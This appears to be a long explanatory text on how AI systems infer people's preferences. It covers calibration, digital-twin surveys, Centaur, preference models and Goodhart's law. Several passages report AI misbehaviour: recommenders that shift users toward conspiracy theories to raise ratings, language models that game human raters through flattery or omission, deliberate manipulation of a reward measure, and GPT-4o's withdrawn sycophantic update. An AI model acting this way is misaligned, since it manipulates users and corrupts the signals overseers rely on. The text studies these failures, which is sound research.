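The assistant loses 1 if it puts out all three drinks. If she always takes her favourite, offering coffee and cocoa will earn 10 whichever function is right, offering all three will earn 9, and offering either pair with tea will earn 7.5 on average. So the assistant offers coffee and cocoa. She takes coffee, and the assistant becomes confident that she likes coffee best.

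If the assistant had offered all three drinks, she would most often have taken cocoa, and it would have drawn the opposite conclusion. If it had offered only tea and coffee, she would have taken tea, a choice that neither function allows. But the assistant has no reason to offer these combinations, so it never sees the evidence against its assumption. It could go wrong even if it knew exactly how often she would pick each drink from each menu. Its predictions would then be perfect, but it would still be mistaken in treating each choice as the best one for her.

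This failure comes from a systematic pattern of choices that no utility function fits. Noise alone needn't cause it, because an assistant can still learn the right utility function from someone who is only noisily rational. An assistant could avoid the failure by including the hypothesis that she has no consistent ranking of the three drinks, and remaining uncertain when her choices fit it.

### *Beyond Preferences* and a reply

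Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that attributes only preferences will struggle to determine how those preferences extend to new options. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates each option by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

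Someone booking a train might compare the options by three standards: quiet, price and departure time. They could weigh these quite differently when travelling to a job interview than to a family funeral, although they care about the same things in both cases. The second stage can also fail to produce an answer, which leaves a preferential gap.

They also think preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They would train it to meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting uncertainty about what a person wants and not pretending to know which of two incomparable options is better. The assistant would still have to learn the user's preferences, but as information about how to help.

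A defender of utility functions can reply that every model simplifies, and that a single number per option is precise, compact and easy to test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They say people can usually weigh their values against one another when buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, and that a reward function can represent the result. The two sides disagree about how far to trust that function outside the context that produced it.

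Attributing reasons may not solve this problem. If the traveller books the quiet carriage because noise gives her migraines, knowing the reason helps predict which hotel room she will want. But behaviour that fits many preferences will usually also fit many reasons. The experiment with swapped photographs also suggests that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "honest", within a more structured model of human thought.

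Practice has apparently changed little. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) still describes most widely deployed systems as relying on the assumption that behaviour that matches people's preferences will also match their values. The brief cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

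### Preferences that the AI can change

A recommender system or a chatbot can change what its users want, whereas the observer in the coffee example doesn't affect the drinker's tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decisions to cover this influence. In the extended model, a person's reward function depends on her state of mind, written θ, and the AI's action affects the next value of θ.

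In one of their examples, a recommender can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them, and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates being shown one at +100. Showing him nothing counts as 0.

| Who rates the conspiracy theories | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
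| The man as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |

A system that maximises the ratings the man gives at each moment will lead him to like conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The attribution "this man likes conspiracy theories" would have been false at the start, but it became true because the system acted as though it were.

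Relying on his original preferences avoids this outcome but causes other problems. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and try to bring him back if he changed his mind. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

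Shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent influence either. A recommender that looks only one step ahead won't try to change users' preferences over time, but it will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses the user's trust. Training on human comparisons has a similar weakness. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a language model can raise its score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out instead of giving a better answer.

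Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, and find that all of them either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows an action plan only if the person would, in every state of mind they could reach, rate it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, this rule only allows the AI to do nothing, which seems right. But the same rule could stop a tutor from teaching a reluctant student to enjoy mathematics.

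These examples and their numbers are invented, so they show which incentives are possible, not how often real systems respond to them. The mathematics also can't determine which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome.

Ordinary measures of accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because if a system predicts that the man will watch conspiracy theories and he does, the prediction counts as correct even if the system made him want to. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's preferences change with the system to how they would have changed without it. A company could estimate this by giving a random group of users recommendations that don't adapt to them, then asking them and the other users months later what they want to see.

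## How accurate and well calibrated are the attributions in ordinary situations?

A system given a lot of information about someone can predict their answers to ordinary survey questions nearly as well as that person can repeat them two weeks later. It is much worse at predicting what they will do with real money, and in some large studies such systems barely distinguished between people of the same age, income and politics.

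### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's predictions into bins by stated probability, compare each bin's probability with how often the event happened, and average the gaps. Suppose a rail company's program predicts whether each of 200 passengers will pay for the quiet carriage:

| Stated probability | Passengers | How many paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 10 points |
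| 60% | 60 | 33 (55%) | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 85 (85%) | 5 points |

Weighting each gap by the number of passengers gives an average of 6 percentage points, known as the expected calibration error.

Of the 200 passengers, 130 (65%) paid, so a program that gave every passenger a 65% chance of paying would have a calibration error of 0 without using any information about them. *Knowing the Store* (2026) reports a real case, in which the task was to predict whether an AI agent's memory covered a given question. The memory covered 5.95% of the questions, and a predictor that always answered 5.95% had a calibration error of 0.0000.

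The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's frequency and the overall rate, so it is high when the predictions separate people who pay from people who don't. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, and is the same for every predictor. The rail company's program scores 0.004 − 0.0475 + 0.2275 = 0.184. The program that always predicts 65% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.2275, which is worse.

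### Predicting particular people

An influential early test was *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer survey questions. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, the model matched people's answers 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85.

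Much of that 0.85 doesn't come from the interviews. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 0.71, and random guessing would have scored about 0.33. Many of the questions are also about facts of people's lives rather than their preferences. For example, if someone mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

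A second project, Twin-2K-500, collected 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions and used them to build "digital twins", models that answer new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their accuracy as about 0.72, or 0.88 after adjusting for how consistently people answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared a total of 1,784 of the same people with their twins across 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

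| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. By this measure, twins given hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and tastes were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts.

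The correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen without the errors getting smaller, using two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the model predicts 3 for both, it is off by 1 each time. If it predicts 3 and 5, it is still off by 1 each time but ranks the two people correctly. Similarly, an assistant might correctly predict which of two travellers cares more about quiet, but not how much either would pay for it.

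The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about anyone than to the answers of the people they represented. Using GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not raise the correlation above 0.23. The twins also tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong, which fits the excessive rationality that Liu and colleagues found. They showed the usual human tendency to accept the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, so in the classic one they may have been reproducing the published result.

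Park and colleagues have rerun their study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The calibration figures below come from 200 of the participants.

| What the model knew | Answers predicted correctly | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.062 |
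| Interview | 69.4% | 0.84 | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 | 0.0014 | 0.102 |
| (The same people two weeks later) | 79.5% | 1.00 | | |

All three versions were well calibrated. Miscalibration is a squared quantity, so even 0.0014 corresponds to a typical gap of about 4 percentage points. But the version given only demographics was the best calibrated and the least informative. A constant forecast of the whole sample's distribution of answers has a resolution of about 0.057, because some answers are common and others rare. Demographics raised this only to 0.062. With the interview and survey answers, the model's Brier score was 28% better than the constant forecast's.

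The richer simulations also represented individuals better than Peng and colleagues' twins did. With both sources of information, the model's answers matched the person's 73% of the time and those of an uninformed copy of itself 64% of the time. With demographics alone, they matched the person's 61% of the time and the uninformed copy's 75% of the time.

The newer model may explain some of this difference, but the questions were also easier to predict from the information available. Survey answers help predict other survey answers, whereas Peng and colleagues tested people on new tasks. A statistical classifier given the survey answers and demographics did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5, at 72.6%, although a classifier needs other people's answers to each question before it can predict anyone's. After collecting the data, three of the researchers, including Park, founded a company that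 develops simulations of this kind.

Choices with real money were much harder to predict. The participants played five games, including one in which they could keep money or entrust it to a stranger who might return more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks. Longer interviews and more survey answers did not make the predictions more accurate.

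Park and colleagues attribute this to the models being too rational, but that can't fully explain the trust game, where the simulations sent 51 to 59% of their money even though sending everything would have earned the most. People sent an average of 68%. A copy of the model with no information about anyone sent 50%, so the simulations seem to have stayed close to the model's default. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

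### Groups and individuals

Survey researchers often care more about totals than about individuals. AI-predicted totals can be poor, even though errors about individuals can cancel out. The Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to build digital twins of members of its American survey panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports three comparisons, covering 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins' totals were off by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

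A large part of the problem was that the twins' answers varied too little. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. None of the twins said that "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump "not too well" or "not at all well", but 35% of people did. These questions are about beliefs and opinions rather than what people want for themselves, but an assistant with the same fault would treat a minority taste as if nobody had it.

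A system can also get the totals right by assigning the right number of each answer to the wrong people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a match between totals doesn't show that individual answers are preserved. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes work on a large European survey in which models recovered almost nothing about individuals, and their success with individuals was unrelated to their success with totals. The same review describes a comparison covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, using the Global Preference Survey, which measures preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. The models' match with individuals was systematic but modest.

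### Trading income against years of life

Some preferences are hard to measure even in people. Few people face a clear choice between a higher income and a longer life, and someone who takes a dangerous job for more pay may like the job for other reasons. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote short stories of whole lives, varying each character's income, age at death, health and hardship at work. They then asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same choices before the human results were public, so it couldn't have learned the results from its training data.

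| Whose choices match | How often |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person, choosing immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person, after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person four weeks apart | 74% |

GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicted a stranger's choice better than another stranger's choice did, partly because people's answers are noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and that without this noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same story in a pair. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference 86% of the time when choosing immediately and 92% after reasoning, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

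On the same estimates, a predictor that always gave the majority's real preference would match about 71% of people's answers. One that gave each individual's real preference would match about 85%, because random answers still match half the time. A predictor could therefore exceed both the 61% agreement between people and the 74% agreement of people with themselves, since both figures come from comparing one noisy answer with another. A normalised accuracy of 1.0 in Park and colleagues' study would likewise leave room for improvement.

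GPT-5.4 also approximated some of the trade-offs people make. When it chose without reasoning first, the income it would give up for a longer life or an easier job was within 50% of the human figure. With reasoning, it was 50 to 150% off, even though it predicted individual choices slightly better. Without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Averaging over many choices with the order varied removes this effect, but an assistant that queries the model only once about a user could easily get a wrong answer because of it.

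The study measures what Americans typically prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a language model can reveal a specific person's preferences. The majority's preference would be the wrong one to attribute to someone in the 20% minority.

### Preference models and disagreement between raters

Noisy and divided raters pose a similar problem for preference models. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that raters comparing answers to everyday requests agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their preference models predicted raters' comparisons with about 72% accuracy, or 70% for raters whose comparisons were not in the training data. This roughly matches the agreement between raters, but as with the life stories, a model's accuracy can exceed that agreement. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in the same year that preference models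 trained on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and that adding comparisons of harmlessness made them slightly underconfident.

Newer benchmarks are harder. In most tasks in RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, a preference model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The RewardBench 2 paper reports that models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. In some tasks, such as mathematics, the best answer is the correct one even if raters would prefer another, so a high score there is better evidence of good judgement than of knowing what people prefer.

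Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong prediction matters little when raters are split 51 to 49. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, instead look for cases where the preference is clearly away from 50% but the models' average prediction favors the other answer. They also point out that a preference model's probability could mean either the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first answer or the chance that one particular person does.

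A preference model can be well calibrated for a group but wrong about each person in it. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and pick them 90% of the time, while the other 40% like long answers and pick short ones only 10% of the time. Across all users, short answers win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. A model that predicts 58% is perfectly calibrated for the group, but the right figure for each individual is 90% or 10%. The model's Bradley–Terry scores for the two answers differ by about 0.3, while each user's own scores would differ by about 2.2. The model therefore represents users as nearly indifferent, though each has a clear preference.

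Pooling can also reverse the majority's preference. Suppose there are now three lengths of answer, and 60% of users rank them short, medium, long, while 40% rank them medium, long, short. Short beats both medium and long 60% of the time, but medium beats long every time. If raters see each pair equally often, medium wins the most comparisons in total, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it the highest score. Comparisons with long answers, which nobody ranks first, thus lead the model to predict that users prefer medium to short, even though most prefer short.

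Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this effect in 2023 and proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree or may be judging by different standards. For the short answer, the range would have one cluster of high scores and another of low ones. This describes the group more accurately, but placing a particular user in one of the clusters still requires information about her.

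### When people choose wrongly

All these tests compare a prediction with something a person chose, said or rated, and people can get those things wrong by their own standards. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that life is priceless but doesn't wear a seatbelt. A system that attributes this to carelessness and one that attributes it to low concern for her safety would both predict that she won't wear one, but only the first attribution would give a system reason to remind her.

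Ratings have the same weakness. A user might give a high rating to confident medical advice that turns out to be wrong. A preference model that predicted her rating would count as accurate, even though she wanted advice that would make her better. Researchers could catch some of these mistakes by asking users again months later, after they have seen the results, but a user who never learned that the advice was wrong would still rate it highly.

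## What happens to the attributions when the situation differs from the training data?

An AI's model of what someone wants can be right in ordinary situations and wrong elsewhere. Outside events can cause the failure, as when a storm strands a traveller in an unfamiliar town. The AI can also cause it by picking whichever action its model of her rates highest, because this tends to select actions the model overrates. In experiments, new situations usually make predictions about people less accurate but not useless. Optimising hard for a flawed model's ratings can do more damage, because past a certain point more optimisation makes the results worse.

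### How much company does he want?

Suppose an assistant plans the days of a retired man who lives alone. In its records he has had between 0 and 3 hours of company a day, and it has an estimate of how much he benefited each time. Two models fit these records, where h is the number of hours:

Model A: benefit = h

Model B: benefit = h − 0.01h³

| Hours of company | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
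| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | about −25 |

The models differ by only 0.27 at 3 hours. If his mood varies much from day to day, the assistant will need many days of records to tell the models apart. A slightly flatter straight line, 0.946h, would stay within 0.11 of model B from 0 to 3 hours.

Suppose his daughter moves in with her four children, and he has company for all 16 of his waking hours. Model A predicts a large benefit and model B predicts serious harm. The assistant did not cause this change, which could just as well have been milder. With a fourth hour of company, for example, model A predicts 4 and model B predicts 3.36.

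Model A always rates more company higher, so an assistant that arranges his visitors to maximise A's rating will fill all 16 hours of his day. He then reaches 16 hours because of the assistant's choice rather than by luck, and the two models' ratings differ more for that schedule than for any other available. An assistant that maximised B's rating would stop at about 5.8 hours.

The cause of the failure also affects how researchers can test for it. They can estimate how often model A fails in new situations by testing it on a random sample. But that sample doesn't reliably show what happens when an assistant optimises, because the assistant doesn't choose schedules at random.

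### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Researchers now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly, to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal when someone optimises for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of them, regressional and extremal, require only an imperfect measure and a search for high scores.

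Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Likewise, suppose the assistant scores activities for the retired man, and

score = benefit + random error

If benefits and errors both follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an activity's expected benefit is half its score. An activity that scores 4 has a benefit of 2 on average. The assistant overestimates the benefit, but it still picks the best activity it can with the information it has.

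An assistant that compares raw scores can pick the wrong activity if some scores are noisier than others. When the errors have a standard deviation of s, the expected benefit is score / (1 + s²). A familiar activity that scores 4 with s = 1 is worth 2 on average, while a strange one that scores 5 with s = 3 is worth only 0.5. The assistant would choose the strange one. The formula, which comes from Bayes' rule, corrects this mistake only if the assistant knows how noisy each score is. Models fitted to data are usually noisiest far from the data, so the correction tends to favour familiar options.

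How often very large errors occur also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is very weak when errors follow a bell curve. But if errors follow a power law and huge errors are more common than huge benefits, a higher score goes with a lower benefit among the top-scoring options.

Searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a model hugely overrates one plan in 1,000 and rates the rest almost perfectly. A search through 10 plans has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one. A search through 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one and pick it, and that plan could easily be no better than one chosen at random.

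Extremal Goodhart happens when the highest scores occur where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe models that leave out a term because it is small in the observed range. In the company example, the omitted term, 0.01h³, is 0.27 at 3 hours and about 41 at 16. The relationship can also change abruptly. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The retired man's benefit might rise in a straight line until he starts losing sleep because of his visitors, and records of three-hour days would not show where that happens.

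*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

### Comparing models with one another

We can call model A wrong at 16 hours only if we have something to compare it with. Steiner doubts that a person has a unique set of true values, so he proposes comparing models of the person with one another. In that comparison, Goodhart's law describes how optimising one model's ratings can drive them away from the ratings of other reasonable models.

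A preference's domain of validity is the range of situations in which those models roughly agree about it. For the retired man, B's figure is 9% below A's at 3 hours, 36% below at 6 hours, and has the opposite sign at 16 hours. The domain has no exact boundary, but 16 hours is clearly outside it, and the assistant can work this out without knowing which model is right.

A test has to compare what the two models imply about a person's preferences as well as his behaviour. If he is too polite to send anyone away, both models might predict that he will sit through 16 hours of visitors, even though they differ on whether he is enjoying it.

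A system that optimises for a model of someone's preferences tends to end up in situations where the model is no longer valid. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so a system that maximises the average would serve this meal over one that all ten models rate 9. Other ways of combining the models would avoid this.

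Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models differ enough. Suppose the assistant had considered only straight lines, such as 0.95h and 1.05h. At 16 hours these give 15.2 and 16.8, so the assistant would wrongly conclude that it was still inside the domain of validity. Someone also has to decide which models count as reasonable. Steiner thinks this should depend partly on people's own preferences about how others interpret them, which an AI would have to learn too. He thinks comparing preferences between models that describe the world in different terms is an open problem.

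One can also describe such disagreements as conflicts between a person's own preferences. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The person deciding may want both to save lives and to avoid killing anyone. These wishes almost never conflict in daily life, so a model that includes only one of them can fit nearly everything she does.

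### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about people in several kinds of new situation. They created Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Each model's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better. Assigning equal probability to every option scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

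| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around the task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

In the new story, a task about spaceships searching for treasure became one about magic carpets. The new structure gave people three options in a gambling task, where Centaur's training data had often included two. The data also included tasks with more than three options, so this change was closer to interpolation than it sounds.

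The logic result is hard to interpret. The questions were based on a law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, giving each answer equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur robustly predicted people's behavior in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

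In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur outperformed those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it couldn't see earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text given to Centaur in the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and on two when they removed everything except the list of choices. When they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did.

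Liu and Ding conclude from this that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But the order to answer "J" is weak evidence for that, because the text still included the person's earlier choices. If those weren't all "J", a good predictor should infer that she isn't following the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text, so it uses some of the context. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside view that four tasks don't refute the wider research programme but do shift the burden of proof onto it.

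Patterns in a person's past choices may be the best evidence about them within one experiment, but they are less useful when circumstances change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two options, where one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning, and people usually switch options within several rounds. A rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds but misses the switch, which shows their interest in the reward most clearly.

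When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. They also tried a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, where the sorting rule changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more errors than people when it played. The evidence conflicts on another gambling task. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as people do, whereas Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more rounds left.

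*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur's success across many experiments doesn't make it a general theory of the mind, because its task is always to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. A travel assistant can work without such a theory, but it does need to make good predictions when the story changes, and Centaur's results on that are mixed.

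### Choosing goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. The people and models played a game in which they chose their own goals, whereas most psychology experiments tell people what to aim for. In each of 144 rounds, a player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, which has two or four ingredients.

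People spread their efforts over the potions. They got the recipe right 40% of the time during the game and 64% in a surprise test afterwards, though nobody paid them extra for learning. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they tended to keep making a potion they had already worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur succeeded less often than people during the game.

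Of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It chose easy potions and repeated its last goal about as often as they did, but it spread its choices over the potions less evenly. People behaved more like one another than any model behaved like any one person. Neither reasoning step by step nor telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as the original participants helped much.

This is only indirect evidence about attributions, because in the main experiment the models chose goals for themselves. The runs in which they played the part of a participant are more relevant, and so are Centaur's runs. A direct test would be to show a model the first half of one person's game and ask which potion she will try next.

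### Preference models on unfamiliar comparisons

Preference models also lose accuracy on new data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained models on one dataset of comparisons about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other datasets about the same quality. The datasets differed in their prompts, answer styles and labelling methods.

In the simplest version, a small model learned from the original labels and then labelled a larger model's training data. On familiar data, the larger model's accuracy was about 1 percentage point below the ceiling that the original labels allowed, but on unfamiliar collections it was 6.4 points below. The small model's mistakes accounted for about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 remained even when the larger model learned from the original labels, so better labels of the same kind would not have closed most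 of the gap.

Le and colleagues reduced the gap somewhat by penalising the larger model when its activations moved too far from their values before this training. In one case, this raised its advantage over the small model on an unfamiliar collection from 0.6 to 4.4 points. This may be because the original language model represented people's preferences more broadly than any one collection of comparisons could teach it to, and narrow training damaged that representation. That explanation would fit Wentworth's hope that prediction alone gives a system a usable representation of what people want. The method didn't help everywhere, though, and Le and colleagues say their experiments can't establish the cause.

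The raters behind different collections may also have had different preferences, so a model could be right about one group and still do badly on another group's comparisons. *RMGAP* (2026) partly avoids this problem by stating the preference in the prompt. It tests whether a preference model gives a higher score to the answer in the requested style. One of the models it tested did so for 70% of pairs, and four others did so for 63 to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models therefore often failed to apply a preference even when they didn't have to infer it.

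Developers especially want to know whether training on easy judgements carries over to hard ones, since people can't reliably judge the hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes training a preference model on easy problems and using it to supervise another model on harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data often gave 70 to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data. For example, if training on hard questions raised a model's score on such questions from 50% to 70%, training on easy ones would raise it to between 64% and 70%. The benefit sometimes began to shrink when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

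Later work is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, not by how difficult people thought they were. Training on only easy or only hard questions didn't consistently improve results across the whole range of difficulty.

Both results come from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to score the test. For a preference that people can't judge, nobody has a reliable answer to score against, and there may not be one.

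### When a system optimises the preference model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effects of optimising harder for a preference model's scores. Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large preference model in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller preference models on its judgements, then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one the smaller model scored highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

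They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score's gain followed these curves:

Best of n: gain = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how much the smaller model's errors worsen them later. The gain rises and then falls under both formulas, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising.

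With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain under best of n is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4. Since d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n for this method, the gain would peak at about 1,400 answers, and picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than picking the best of about six.

Larger preference models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. But the gold scores came from a larger model, so the curves show how far a smaller model's ratings differ from that model's, and people might have disagreed with both. Gao and colleagues also discuss causal Goodhart, another of the four mechanisms. If informative answers tend to be long, a preference model may learn to reward length, and optimising for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In the fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, the optimised system deliberately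 manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of this, but they warned that their curves might not hold for systems that were. That warning matters more now because today's systems are far more capable.

Optimisation can itself produce unfamiliar data. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that people usually compare answers from one version of a language model, and training then produces a version that writes different answers. The preference model may predict held-out comparisons well and still judge the new answers badly, so a developer who tests it only on those comparisons won't notice the problem. The book recommends also checking the preference model's calibration and inspecting answers with extreme scores.

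In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The ratings were evidence of what users liked in individual answers, but optimising for them helped to produce a model that many users disliked.

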